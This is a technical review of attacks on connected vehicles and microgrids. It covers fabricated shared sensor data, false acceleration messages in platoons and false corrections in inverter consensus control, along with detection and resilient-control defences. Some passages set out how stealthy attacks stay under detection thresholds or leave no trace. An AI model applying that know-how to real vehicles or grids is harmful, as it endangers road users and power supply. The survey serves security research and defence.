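# Adversarial attacks on cooperative perception and control set-points in connected vehicles and microgrids

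## How vehicles share what they see and how microgrids share control targets

In cooperative perception, also called collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor information by radio with each other or with roadside units and detect surrounding objects from the combined data. A microgrid is a local group of generators, batteries and loads that can run connected to the main grid or alone. Many of its sources feed in through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current and coordinate over a data network to set the voltage, frequency and power that each should hold. In both systems, a machine's behaviour depends on data sent by other machines, so an attacker who controls one participant can change how the others behave without touching their hardware.

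*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) showed that false sensor data from one car can make another car's driving software stop for a vehicle that does not exist. The test emulated a scene using data recorded at Mcity, a mock town in Michigan for testing vehicles, so no car on the road braked. One car was turning right on a green light. A second car, under the attacker's control, stood on another road more than 30 metres away and sent sensor data that contained a fake vehicle moving across the path of the turn. The fake vehicle appeared in the turning car's detections in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Baidu Apollo, the software that planned the car's movements, planned a stop to give way.

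A false report can similarly shift the frequency of a microgrid. Suppose four inverters should run at 50 hertz, and each keeps adjusting its frequency towards the average of the 50 hertz reference and the other three inverters' reports. If one inverter always reports 49 hertz, the other three settle at 49.5 hertz, halfway between the reference and the false value. *Distributed Resilient Secondary Control for Microgrids with Attention-based Weights* (Li and Wang, 2024) cites Chinese national standards that allow a deviation of 1%, or half a hertz, in power grids below 3,000 megawatts, so this one report shifts the other inverters by the full allowance. A false report of 48 hertz would pull the other three down to 49 hertz.

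In both cases the false data changed a set-point, the target value a controller is meant to hold. A car's set-points include its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front, and an inverter's include its voltage, frequency and power output. The controllers that turned these targets into braking and electric current worked as designed but held the wrong target, so an inspection of the victim's own hardware would find no fault. Dán (2025) treats the two systems together for this reason in the lecture slides *From Pixels to Policies*. His vehicle example runs from sensing through perception, fusion, prediction and planning to control, and an attack early in that chain can compromise everything after it. His microgrid example is the networked control layer that sets the inverters' power.

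### Why vehicles share sensor data, and how

Occlusion and range limit what a car's sensors can detect. Most of this research uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance by bouncing light off surfaces. It records nothing behind a parked lorry, and because its beams spread out, a distant pedestrian returns only a handful of points. Connected vehicles can already exchange short status messages with their position, speed and heading, but these describe only the sender, not a cyclist whom the sender's scanner detects and the receiver's does not. Sharing sensor data fills that gap, but it also creates the security problem, because shared data are most useful where the receiving car has no measurement of its own to compare them with.

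*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, describes the most common design for sharing what vehicles see. Each vehicle scans its surroundings with a laser to produce a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points that the laser hit. An onboard neural network encodes the cloud as a feature map, a grid of numbers in which each cell corresponds to a patch of road. The vehicle transmits this map over V2X (vehicle-to-everything) radio, which links vehicles with one another and with roadside units. The vehicle that receives the data and acts on them is called the ego vehicle, and it is the victim in an attack. The vehicles and roadside units that send it data are called collaborators.

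The ego vehicle then aligns each received grid with its own position and heading, fuses the grids into one, and runs a detector that outputs a box and a confidence score for each object. The cycle repeats 10 to 20 times a second.

Alignment is sensitive to small errors in heading and timing. A heading error of 0.2 degrees displaces an object 50 metres away by about 17 centimetres, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds. Software can correct much of this error but never all of it, so honest participants, those that send what their sensors measured, will always disagree a little about where things are. Any check on incoming data has to tolerate that disagreement, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping false data within the tolerance.

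### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Designs differ in how much they process data before sending it. This determines how much radio bandwidth a system needs and what kind of false data a dishonest sender can transmit.

| Fusion type | Data sent | Bandwidth | What a sender can falsify | What limits the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Raw sensor data, such as point clouds | Highest | Individual laser points | Points must fit the scanner's beam angles, density and shadows |
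| Intermediate | Feature maps | Moderate, less with compression | Numbers in the grid cells | Honest collaborators' features compete with the false ones |
| Late | Finished boxes with position, size and class | Lowest | Whole objects | An honest collaborator may still report the true object |

Early fusion keeps the most information and can recover an object that no single vehicle would have detected, because it combines faint traces from several viewpoints. Hu and colleagues treat it mainly as a near upper bound on performance, because sending raw point clouds strains current radio links. To insert a fake car, an attacker must compute where the laser beams would have struck it and replace the real points with those. This requires no knowledge of the victim's neural network, but the fake car must also cast a shadow in the point cloud, since a solid object without one reveals the forgery.

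In intermediate fusion, the receiver has much less to check. Physics constrains where a laser point can be, but a feature value is a number inside a neural network, and the receiver can verify little beyond whether it falls in the normal range. However, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, found that simply replacing features rarely moves a detected car, because honest vehicles contribute features of similar strength that show it in its true place. The attacker has to compute changes that survive the merging, usually with white-box knowledge, meaning full access to the victim's model. Vehicles in such a system typically run the same network, so the attacker can get this access by studying the copy in its own car.

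An attacker can falsify late fusion without such computation by sending a false bounding box. When several boxes overlap, the usual merging rule keeps the one with the highest confidence score, so a shifted box with a high score can displace the correct one. Across 300 simulated scenarios, Zhang, Jin and colleagues inserted false cars under late fusion in 98.7% of attempts but removed real ones in only 0.3%, because one correct report was enough to keep a real car in the result.

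The two groups rank the difficulty of attacking the other designs differently. Zhang, Zhang and Mao call intermediate fusion the hardest to attack. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that early fusion gave the attacker finer control over where the false box landed, while intermediate fusion produced false objects with higher confidence scores. Most attack research has focused on intermediate fusion, although the standardised perception messages carry lists of detected objects, which is a form of late fusion.

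### How a platoon keeps its gaps

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another automatically at short gaps and share control data directly. Each follower's set-point is a gap that grows with speed. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) calculates this gap as a fixed distance plus a time gap multiplied by the speed. With a fixed distance of 3 metres and a time gap of half a second, a car at 90 kilometres an hour aims to stay 15.5 metres behind the one in front. Its radar measures the actual gap, and the controller accelerates or brakes to remove the difference.

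A vehicle that follows another by radar alone reacts late, because the gap has to shrink before it brakes. Each vehicle behind it adds its own delay, so light braking at the front can become hard braking at the back. Each vehicle therefore also announces its acceleration by radio. The follower adds the announced value to its own command and begins to brake at almost the same moment as the car ahead. A platoon is called string stable when disturbances do not grow as they pass down the line, and the radio data let vehicles keep that property at short distances. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) warns that, because of this dependence on radio data, one compromised channel might destabilise a whole platoon.

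In a simulation in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the fifth car received false shared data that placed the three vehicles ahead 80 metres farther away than they were. It accelerated to close the apparent gap and struck the fourth car 53 seconds after the attack began. When the false data instead gave a tenth of the leading vehicles' true speed, the fifth car slowed sharply and delayed the sixth by 3.87 seconds. A real car with a working radar would measure the gap itself, which would contradict an 80-metre error. It cannot measure the acceleration of the car ahead as promptly, so the shared acceleration is more vulnerable to false data than the shared position.

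### The three control layers of a microgrid

Microgrid engineers divide control by speed. Primary control runs inside each inverter on local measurements, with cycle times of milliseconds. It usually uses droop control, which lowers the inverter's frequency as its power output rises. According to *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026), droop control comes from the governors of large rotating generators and is central to grid-forming inverters, which can sustain a grid by themselves.

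If inverters lower their frequency steadily from 50 hertz at no load to 49.5 hertz at full load, they run at 49.7 hertz at 60% load. All inverters on a connected network settle at the same frequency, so each one that follows this rule supplies 60% of its rating, which is 6 kilowatts for a 10-kilowatt unit and 30 for a 50-kilowatt unit. The inverters share the load in proportion to their ratings without exchanging messages, but the frequency stays below its nominal value as long as there is load.

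Secondary control removes that leftover error, and does the same for voltage. It shifts each inverter's droop line up or down until the frequency returns to nominal, which requires the inverters to share their values. In the distributed version they use consensus, in which each unit repeatedly moves towards its neighbours' values until all of them agree. *Agent Based Distributed Control of Islanded Microgrid* (2017) describes a laboratory test of normal operation, in which hardware controllers ran five inverter-based sources that a computer simulated in real time. After a change in load, droop control held the frequency steady but away from 50 hertz. The controllers then exchanged their measured deviations, averaged them and sent the corrections, and the frequency returned to 50 hertz after about 20 seconds.

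Tertiary control operates over minutes to hours. It schedules each generator's output based on electricity prices and arranges the exchange of power with the main grid.

Primary control can run on local data, while the two layers above it need a network, as Intriago, Liberati and colleagues (2023) note in *Residual-Based Detection of Attacks in Cyber-Physical Inverter-Based Microgrids*. Secondary control is the usual target because it needs the network and acts within seconds, far sooner than an operator would notice a bad schedule. Few units receive the reference directly. In Li and Wang's 17-generator example, five units do, the others get it from their neighbours, and the most distant are four links away. A unit in the middle of that chain that sends false values affects every unit beyond it. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers*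 (2026) models these false values as additions to the correction signals, such as a constant bias, a slowly growing bias or an oscillation.

### The insider attacker

Most research on cooperative perception assumes an insider attacker, a legitimate, authenticated participant that sends false content. In Zhang, Jin and colleagues' version, the attacker physically controls at least one vehicle and can change its sensor readings, software and outgoing messages. The attacker cannot break the cryptography that protects other vehicles' messages, and cannot take over every car near the victim, which the researchers consider too costly on a busy road.

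Zhang, Zhang and Mao also assume that the attacker knows the perception model but not the victim's tracking, prediction and planning software. The attacker must compute and transmit its falsified data in under 50 milliseconds, so it cannot wait to see what the other vehicles send in the same frame. An attack that needs the other vehicles' current data may therefore work on a stored dataset but fail on a road.

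Li and Wang describe the electrical equivalent, dividing misbehaving units into two groups. Units in one group send false states to their neighbours, but their internal control stays intact and they keep supplying power, so they look healthy electrically. The model also covers faulty equipment, because a broken sensor and an attacker can send the same value over the network.

Every defence against insiders depends on an assumption about how many there are. Li and Wang assume a limit on how many misbehaving neighbours a normal unit can have, then study the hard case in which these neighbours outnumber the normal ones. A rule that discards outliers can fail there because the true values are the outliers. For cars, Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose a check that needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the disputed spot.

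### What a digital signature proves

Vehicles and microgrid devices can authenticate messages with digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message, and a certificate from a recognised authority links that key to an admitted vehicle or device. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way.

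A valid signature doesn't show where the numbers came from, and neither does encryption. In the Mcity case, the attacker alters the point cloud first, and the car's own software then packs the result into a message and signs it as usual. Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out that V2X security standards in general protect data only once they enter a protocol message, and fabrication happens before that.

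Signing closer to the sensor would narrow the gap. The perception software could run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor where the car's owner cannot alter it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider this hard to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Even a perfect version would sign whatever the sensor recorded, including a staged scene.

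### Outsiders and spoofed sensors

Signatures stop an outsider who forges or alters messages. For cooperative perception, *CP-Guard+* (2025) distinguishes between a malicious participant that sends altered feature maps and a man in the middle who changes them in transit. In many microgrids this distinction makes little practical difference. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detection-Triggered Recursive Impact Mitigation against Secondary False Data Injection Attacks in Microgrids* that Modbus, a communication protocol widely recommended for secondary control, has weak provisions for encryption, authentication and key management. An intruder who reaches the network can change what one inverter sends to another, so the receiving controller gets the same false number an insider could have sent. Better authentication would stop only the intruder.

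Blocking messages is a separate threat because signatures cannot restore data that never arrived. A car that loses its collaborators' data still has its own sensors, but it can no longer see around the corner. An inverter has less to fall back on. In the 2026 microgrid classification study, a denial-of-service attack freezes the frequency correction at its last value, and the generators drift apart in frequency and voltage.

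Sensor spoofing targets a single vehicle's own measurements, for example with laser pulses fired at its LiDAR or counterfeit satellite positioning signals. It works even on cars that share no data, so most studies of cooperative perception leave it out. But a physical attack can also exploit data sharing. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) place a specially shaped object on or near the road that one honest car's detector misses and the other cars' detectors find. A defence that checks for disagreement between cars then attributes the conflict to the honest car and discounts its data, even though every signature is valid and no participant has sent a false message.

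### The measures

Most experiments on perception start from the overlap score, or IoU (intersection over union), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, a box shifted forward by 1 metre scores 0.6, while one shifted sideways by 1 metre scores 0.33. Researchers commonly count a detection as correct above 0.5 or 0.7, so a sideways error of one metre can turn a correct detection into a miss.

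Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's overall performance by combining precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, over all confidence thresholds. It runs from 0 to 1, and papers often give it as a percentage. AP is a poor guide to targeted attacks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues inserted or removed a chosen object in more than 86% of attempts under early and intermediate fusion, while AP away from the target fell by less than 4 percentage points.

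Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and each study defines that goal for itself. Zhang, Jin and colleagues count an inserted car as a success if the detected box has any overlap with the intended position, while Zhang, Zhang and Mao require an overlap above 0.5. Liu, Wang and colleagues count a success when the defence penalises the honest car. The success rates in these three papers are therefore not directly comparable.

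Studies score a defence on two rates. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold raises both. At a false positive rate of 3%, a defence that judges ten frames a second would raise 18 false alarms a minute. The scores also depend on what a study counts as a case. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested their own defence against the removal of objects under intermediate fusion, it flagged 83.6% of the attacks at the targeted spot. Its true positive rate over the whole scene was 42.5%, but that count also included objects that the object detector had missed with no attacker involved.

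## Mathematical results on false data in cooperative control

The control laws of microgrids and platoons are simple enough to solve on paper. A solution gives the exact effect of a false message on a set-point for every attack that fits its assumptions, whereas a simulation covers only the attacks its programmers chose. However, real inverters and cars only partly meet these assumptions.

### A false correction in a microgrid

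Secondary control has to remove the frequency error that droop control leaves, without upsetting the sharing of load. Simpson-Porco, Shafiee and colleagues (2015), in *Secondary Frequency and Voltage Control of Islanded Microgrids via Distributed Averaging*, do this with two equations for each inverter:

ωᵢ = ω₀ − mᵢPᵢ + Ωᵢ

kᵢ dΩᵢ/dt = −(ωᵢ − ω₀) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ)

The upper equation is droop control with a correction added. The frequency ωᵢ of inverter i starts from the nominal value ω₀, falls by mᵢ for each unit of power Pᵢ that the inverter supplies, and rises by the correction Ωᵢ. The lower equation sets how the correction changes. It grows while the frequency is too low, and it moves towards the corrections that neighbouring inverters send. The weight aᵢⱼ sets how strongly the value from neighbour j counts, and the constant kᵢ sets how fast the correction changes.

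Once the microgrid settles, all inverters run at one frequency ω and the corrections stop changing, so the left side of the lower equation is zero. If the weights are symmetric (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ), summing that equation over all n inverters cancels the differences Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ, because each appears twice with opposite signs. This leaves n(ω − ω₀) = 0, so the frequency returns to nominal. The corrections must then all be equal, which shifts every droop line by the same amount and keeps the load sharing intact. *Synchronization and Power Sharing for Droop-Controlled Inverters in Islanded Microgrids* (Simpson-Porco, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) had already proved for an earlier version of the law that a stable settled state exists if and only if droop control alone has one.

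Neither paper includes an attacker, but adding one takes a single extra term. Suppose one inverter receives a neighbour's correction with a constant false offset d. Its equation gains the term a·d, where a is the weight of that link. Nothing cancels this term in the sum, so n(ω − ω₀) = a·d, and the whole microgrid settles away from nominal by

ω − ω₀ = a·d/n

With four inverters, a weight of 1 and an offset of 0.4 hertz, the frequency settles at 50.1 hertz instead of 50. If the attacker sends the same false value to all three neighbours, three equations gain the term and the shift is 0.3 hertz. A larger microgrid therefore reduces the shift from one false link. If a compromised unit reports to every other unit, however, the shift is a·d(n − 1)/n, which approaches a·d as the microgrid grows.

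Al-Karsani, Khanbaghi and Zečević (2025) build on this law in *A Connectively Stable and Robust Distributed Frequency and Voltage Control Scheme*, but warn that it might not guarantee robustness to combined disturbances of the network and the physical grid.

### Load sharing and growing offsets

The false offset also stops the corrections from agreeing, which can do more harm than the frequency shift. If all four inverters exchange data with one another, the victim's correction settles d/n, or 0.1 hertz, above the other three. On a droop line that falls by 0.5 hertz between no load and full load, 0.1 hertz corresponds to 20% of an inverter's rating. If four equal inverters should each run at 60% of their rating, the victim would instead run at 75% and the others at 55%. If the load rose to 90% of total capacity, the victim would have to supply 105% of its rating.

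When the false value goes to all three neighbours, the compromised unit supplies 45% and the other three supply 65% each. Lowering the weight a reduces the frequency shift but leaves these percentages unchanged, because a weaker link reduces both the false value's effect on the victim and the correction towards agreement.

An attacker can also upset the load sharing without changing the frequency. Suppose the attacker adds the false 0.1 hertz inside one inverter, to its own correction just before use. The inverters still send each other true reports, so the sum again gives ω = ω₀. But that inverter supplies 20 percentage points more of its rating than the others, while a frequency meter shows a steady 50 hertz.

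If the offset grows steadily, the frequency never settles. In the example with a single false link, if the offset grows by 0.004 hertz each second, slowly enough for the inverters to keep up, the frequency climbs by 0.001 hertz a second and passes the half-hertz allowance after more than eight minutes. But at 60% load, the victim reaches its full rating after about four and a half minutes, when the frequency is only 0.27 hertz too high, so an alarm based on frequency alone would come late.

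Some control laws drift even under a constant offset because nothing in them pulls the average back to its reference. *False Data Injection Attacks and the Distributed Countermeasure in DC Microgrids* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives such a case for a direct-current microgrid whose secondary control accumulates the differences between the inverters' relative current outputs. These differences cancel in the sum when the readings are correct, but the error from a constant false current reading does not. The average correction therefore grows for as long as the reading stays false, and the average voltage grows linearly.

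Voltage control in alternating-current microgrids has the same weakness, to a degree that depends on tuning. Inverters in these microgrids also share reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle and supports the voltage. Simpson-Porco and colleagues showed in 2015 that a controller generally cannot both hold every voltage at nominal and share reactive power exactly, so their control law has a gain ξ that sets the compromise. If the n inverters have equal gains and symmetric weights b, summing the voltage equations shows that a false offset q in one report of relative reactive power shifts the average voltage by b·q/(nξ). Halving ξ to improve sharing doubles the shift. At ξ = 0, the controller regulates only sharing, and the voltage drifts without settling.

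### A false acceleration in a platoon

For platoons, Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2023), in *Impact Sensitivity Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Against Resource-Limited Adversaries*, analyse a common control law. In its simplest setting it reads

h du/dt + u = k_p e + k_d de/dt + u_ahead

Here u is the acceleration the follower commands and h is the time gap. The gap error e is the measured gap minus the target gap, so it is negative when the car is too close. The last term, u_ahead, is the acceleration the car in front announces by radio. The gains k_p and k_d set how strongly the follower reacts to the gap error and to its rate of change.

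Let the car ahead cruise at constant speed but announce a false acceleration b. After the follower has settled, it no longer accelerates and its gap no longer changes, so u and both rates of change are zero. What is left is 0 = k_p e + b, or

e = −b/k_p

Huisman and colleagues use k_p = 0.2, so a false announcement of 1 metre per second squared brings the follower 5 metres too close. With the same spacing rule as before, 3 metres plus half a second of travel, a car at 90 kilometres an hour settles 10.5 metres behind the car ahead instead of 15.5. The error is 5 metres at any speed, but the target gap shrinks as the car slows. Below 4 metres per second, about 14 kilometres an hour, the target gap is less than 5 metres, so the cars would touch unless some other system braked.

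A higher k_p would shrink the error but make the follower react more sharply to radar noise. Engineers can program this law in infinitely many ways that behave identically when all data are true but can behave differently when some are false. Huisman and colleagues compared two, allowing the attacker to bias a sensor by at most 1 unit. They calculated the reachable set, which is the set of gaps and speeds such an attack could push the car into, and used its volume as a measure of danger. For a bias on the car's own acceleration sensor, the volume was 338 in one version and 3,523 in the other. Solving both versions for a constant bias of 1 metre per second squared gives a gap error of 1.75 metres in the safer version and 18.25 metres in the other, which explains the factor of ten.

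The two versions were almost equally exposed to false data sent by radio. One uses the intended acceleration of the car ahead and the other its measured acceleration, and a false value in either produced a reachable set with a volume of roughly 950 to 970. *Optimal Controller Realizations against False Data Injections in Cooperative Driving* (2024) presents a method for computing the version with the smallest reachable set. This method has the advantage of leaving the platoon's behavior unchanged when there is no attack, whereas robust redesigns often compromise string stability, according to the paper.

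These volumes are upper estimates because the researchers enclose the true reachable set in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is easier to compute. If the ellipsoid contains no collision states, no attack within the limits can cause a collision. Otherwise, an attack that causes one may or may not exist.

### String stability

*Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines string stability in terms of acceleration. A platoon is string stable if, over any period, each follower's squared acceleration, summed over time, is no larger than that of the car ahead, provided that the cars start at their target gaps and all messages are true. The definition allows equality because a lasting change of speed at the front must reach every car in full.

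Suppose the leading car's acceleration rises and falls slowly, once every 12.6 seconds. With Huisman and colleagues' gains and no radio delay, each follower reproduces 97% of the swing of the car in front, so the tenth follower has 74% of the original swing. Without the radio announcements, the same gains magnify the swing by 15% per car, and the tenth follower swings almost four times as hard as the leader. An attacker can therefore make a stable platoon unstable just by blocking the radio, unless the cars also lengthen their gaps.

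A false announcement of constant size shortens only the victim's gap. The victim speeds up, closes 5 metres and stops accelerating. The cars behind receive true reports of what the victim does, so each follows smoothly and ends 5 metres further forward with its own gap unchanged. String stability protects those cars, but not the gap that the attack shortened. Eslami and Yu prove more generally that an error in one link can raise the acceleration of the car that receives it, but the cars behind do not amplify it further. Their bound limits the long-run average of the squared acceleration, so it does not rule out brief, violent braking.

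### Residual tests and observers

A residual test compares received readings with a model's predictions and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold. The simplest version uses readings from a single moment. If meters show 40 and 60 amperes entering a junction on two lines and 100 leaving on a third, the residual is zero. If an attacker changes the 60 to 70, the residual is 10 amperes. If the attacker also changes the 100 to 110, the residual is zero again.

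A stronger version also tracks the system over time with an observer, which is software that runs a model of the physical system alongside the real one, feeds it the same commands, and keeps correcting its estimate with the measurements. An inverter can use an observer to check whether a neighbour's reported voltages and currents follow from one another as the electrical equations require. Loads complicate this because the observer has no data on when consumers switch devices on. Liu and colleagues use an unknown-input observer, designed so that the effect of the unmeasured load drops out of the calculation and does not set off an alarm.

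Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a test that checks each moment separately can never detect an attack that changes the physical system itself, since every snapshot of the disturbed system is still consistent. They also proved that a monitor that tracks measurements over time can detect many such attacks, possibly with fewer sensors.

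### Attacks that leave no trace

Some attacks escape every monitor that relies on the model and the measurements, whatever its threshold. Pasqualetti and colleagues state the condition for linear systems, in which effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes. An attack is undetectable exactly when the system could have produced the same measurements at every moment without an attack, from some other starting state, so the monitor cannot distinguish the attack from attack-free operation.

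Suppose a follower in a platoon checks another car's reported position against its reported speed and known acceleration. If the sender adds 20 metres to every position, the reports match those of a car that really started 20 metres further ahead. If the position error grows by 1 metre each second and the reported speed is also 1 metre per second too high, the reports match those of a car that really started 1 metre per second faster. The check leaves a residual only when the false reports are inconsistent with each other, for example when the position error grows but the reported speed is true. The follower's radar would expose a false position for the car directly ahead, but it cannot measure the cars further ahead that this one hides.

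The condition also has an algebraic form that engineers can test on a design. They write the system as

E dx/dt = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du

where x is the physical state, y the measurements and u the attacker's signal. An undetectable attack exists if some number s, some non-zero state x and some attack g satisfy

(sE − A)x = Bg and Cx + Dg = 0

The attack moves the state at a rate set by s while its total effect on the measurements stays at zero. Control engineers call this hidden motion the system's zero dynamics. If s is positive, the hidden deviation grows exponentially, and the equipment may fail before any reading changes.

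Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the full model and state. Operators can inject a secret test signal to catch replay attacks, which play back old recordings that lack the signal's effect, but an attack that meets the algebraic condition works without knowledge of the test signal. Identifying the falsified signals is harder than detecting an attack. To identify any k falsified signals, the design must leave no undetectable attack on 2k signals or fewer. For 20 signals, of which up to two may be falsified, checking this condition takes 4,845 separate tests.

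*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames, Sandberg and Johansson, 2015) counts an attack as stealthy if the residual stays below the alarm threshold, so the attack need not be perfectly invisible. The paper ranks attackers by their knowledge of the model and by the channels they can read or alter. A monitor that also watches speed would detect the false announcement of 1 metre per second squared, because the car's speed never rises. But if the monitor tolerates an error of 0.1, an attacker can keep up a false announcement of that size indefinitely. The formula −b/k_p then gives a gap half a metre too short, so the detector's threshold limits the damage an undetected attacker can do.

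### Reconstructing and subtracting the false value

An observer can sometimes estimate the false offset as well as detect it, and the controller can then subtract it. In the method of Liu and colleagues, after an alarm, each inverter measures the current on the power line that joins it to its neighbour and uses it to calculate the neighbour's voltage. If the inverter is at 48 volts and 2 amperes flow towards it through a resistance of 0.5 ohms, the neighbour must be at 49 volts, so a message that reports 52 volts contains a false 3 volts. Once the voltage has settled, the method recovers the false part of the reported current from the observer's residual. Liu and colleagues prove that the remaining error stays within a limit set by the noise, even if the attacker alters every communication link. The method needs extra current sensors. To save money, they cover only enough lines to secure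 a spanning tree, the smallest set of links that still connects all units, which takes four links for five units.

Cars have no power line between them, so Eslami and Yu create the second route in software. Each sender feeds its position, speed and acceleration into a small filter and transmits the filter's output as well. The filter switches between settings on a schedule that sender and receiver generate from a shared secret number and synchronised clocks. If one setting multiplies its input by 1 and another by 2, an attacker who adds 2 metres per second to the reported speed must add 2 to the filter output under the first setting and 4 under the second, so no constant pair of offsets fits both. This is consistent with Pasqualetti and colleagues' theorem, which concerns systems whose equations never change.

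Eslami and Yu prove that the estimation error depends on how fast the false offset changes, not on its size. A constant offset of any size disappears from the control law over time. With their settings, the guaranteed bound on the initial error shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 3.5 seconds. The proof doesn't limit the number of attacked links, but it assumes that senders are honest. An insider could feed false motion into its own filter, and the two transmissions would then agree.

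### Discarding extreme values

Filtered consensus discards extreme values without estimating the false one. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang, Koutsoukos and Sundaram, 2013) analyses the best-known rule, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), which is meant to tolerate F attackers among each unit's neighbours. Each unit discards up to F of the largest received values above its own and up to F of the smallest below it, then averages the rest with its own value.

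In an example with F = 1, five inverters all exchange data with one another. Four honest inverters hold corrections of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 hertz, and the fifth always reports 1.00. With plain averaging, all four honest units move to 0.40, then to 0.52, and eventually converge to 1.00. With the filter, each honest unit discards the 1.00. The three higher units also discard the 0.10, the lowest honest value, and move to 0.30. The lowest unit has nothing below it to discard, so it moves to 0.25 and then converges to 0.30 with the others.

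The result lies within the range of the honest values, as the theorem guarantees, but it differs from the honest average of 0.25. *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?* (Ballotta, Como and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tasks need the exact average, and averaging measured deviations in a microgrid controller is one of them.

The filter also needs a well-connected network, because it discards true information along with false. In a network of two groups of five inverters, for example, each inverter might exchange data with everyone in its own group and one partner in the other. If one group holds 0.10 hertz and the other 0.30, every inverter receives a single value from outside its group and discards it as the extreme one. The groups never agree, even though there is no attack and each inverter has five neighbours.

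LeBlanc and colleagues formalised the requirement as r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its units, at least one group contains a unit with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The two-group network above is only 1-robust. A (2F + 1)-robust network guarantees agreement against F attackers in each unit's neighbourhood, so a 3-robust network is enough for one attacker per neighbourhood. A 3-robust network needs at least five units, each with at least three neighbours.

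The number of links needed rises quickly with robustness. A ring of 17 generators has 17 links and is 1-robust. An engineer could make the network 3-robust by connecting five units fully, which takes 10 links, and then joining each of the other 12 to any three units already in the network. This takes 46 links in total, compared with 136 for connecting every pair. Tolerating two attackers per neighbourhood would require at least five neighbours for each unit and at least nine units in total, which is more than many microgrids have.

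Where the network does not meet the condition, the guarantee no longer holds, and Ballotta and colleagues note that the outcome is then difficult to characterise. They propose a rule whose performance degrades gradually. Each unit mixes its neighbours' average with its own original value, which has a fixed weight λ. In the five-inverter example with λ = 0.5, the honest units end between 0.33 and 0.47 hertz, with an average of 0.40 instead of 1.00. They no longer agree exactly, which in a microgrid would mean unequal loading. Ballotta and colleagues found that this rule can outperform W-MSR in simulations where the malicious units send noisy, fixed values rather than adapting their attack.

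### Bounded and unbounded injections

Other designs accept every message and limit the effect of false ones. Strong feedback can be enough if the attacker's signal stays below some size. *Auxiliary Network-Enabled Attack Detection and Resilient Control of Islanded AC Microgrid* (Vaishnav, Jain and Sharma, 2024) pairs each generator with a virtual one in a hidden software layer that exchanges data over its own network. Real and virtual units push against each other with a gain β. Solving the equations for a constant attack shows that this shrinks the frequency error by a factor of 1 + β², so β = 3 makes it ten times smaller. The error never reaches zero, and it grows in proportion to the attack. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot reach the hidden layer.

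Al-Karsani and colleagues treat the neighbours' influence as a disturbance of limited strength. They compute feedback gains that keep the microgrid stable for every combination of working and broken links, so it also stays stable when units connect or disconnect during operation.

No fixed gain can contain an attack that keeps growing. Adaptive control adjusts its own compensation while it runs, and its simplest form shows why this works. Suppose an attack δ(t) pushes an error y away from zero, and the controller subtracts a compensation c:

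dy/dt = −y + δ(t) − c and dc/dt = κy

The compensation grows as long as an error remains. If the attack grows at a constant rate r, the error settles at r/κ, where κ is the gain. For an attack that grows by 0.02 hertz a second and a gain of 0.5, the error stays at 0.04 hertz, whereas without compensation it would reach almost 1.2 hertz within a minute. Liu and colleagues credit Zuo and colleagues with a secondary controller that adapts in this general way to bounded and unbounded biases on control commands. All such schemes need a true reading of the error, because if the attacker falsifies the measurement, the controller corrects an error that does not exist.

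*Resilient Hierarchical Power Control for Hybrid GFL/GFM Microgrids Under Mixed Cyber-Attacks* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of false reports from neighbours by reducing a report's weight exponentially as it departs from the unit's own value. The method measures the departure at the present moment, as a recent average and over a longer history, so that slow drift also counts. The weighting greatly reduces the effect of large falsehoods, but a modest one can do more damage. If two honest neighbours match the unit and the sensitivity is 1, a false report 5 units away moves the weighted average by 0.02, while one only 1 unit away moves it by 0.16. Ding and colleagues prove that the error eventually stays within a limit, provided that the attacker controls at most a set number of the links into each unit.

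### Where the proofs stop

Most of these results rest on linear equations, but a successful attack pushes equipment out of its linear range. An inverter cannot supply 105% of its rating for long, so the load-sharing formula fails when it predicts an overload. Ding and colleagues describe how the controller's internal total can then keep growing after the output has hit its limit, and how the wrong value spreads through the network. The platoon proofs depend on similar simplifying assumptions. Eslami and Yu assume that all vehicles change driving mode at the same instant and that their speeds return to an agreed cruising speed after any manoeuvre.

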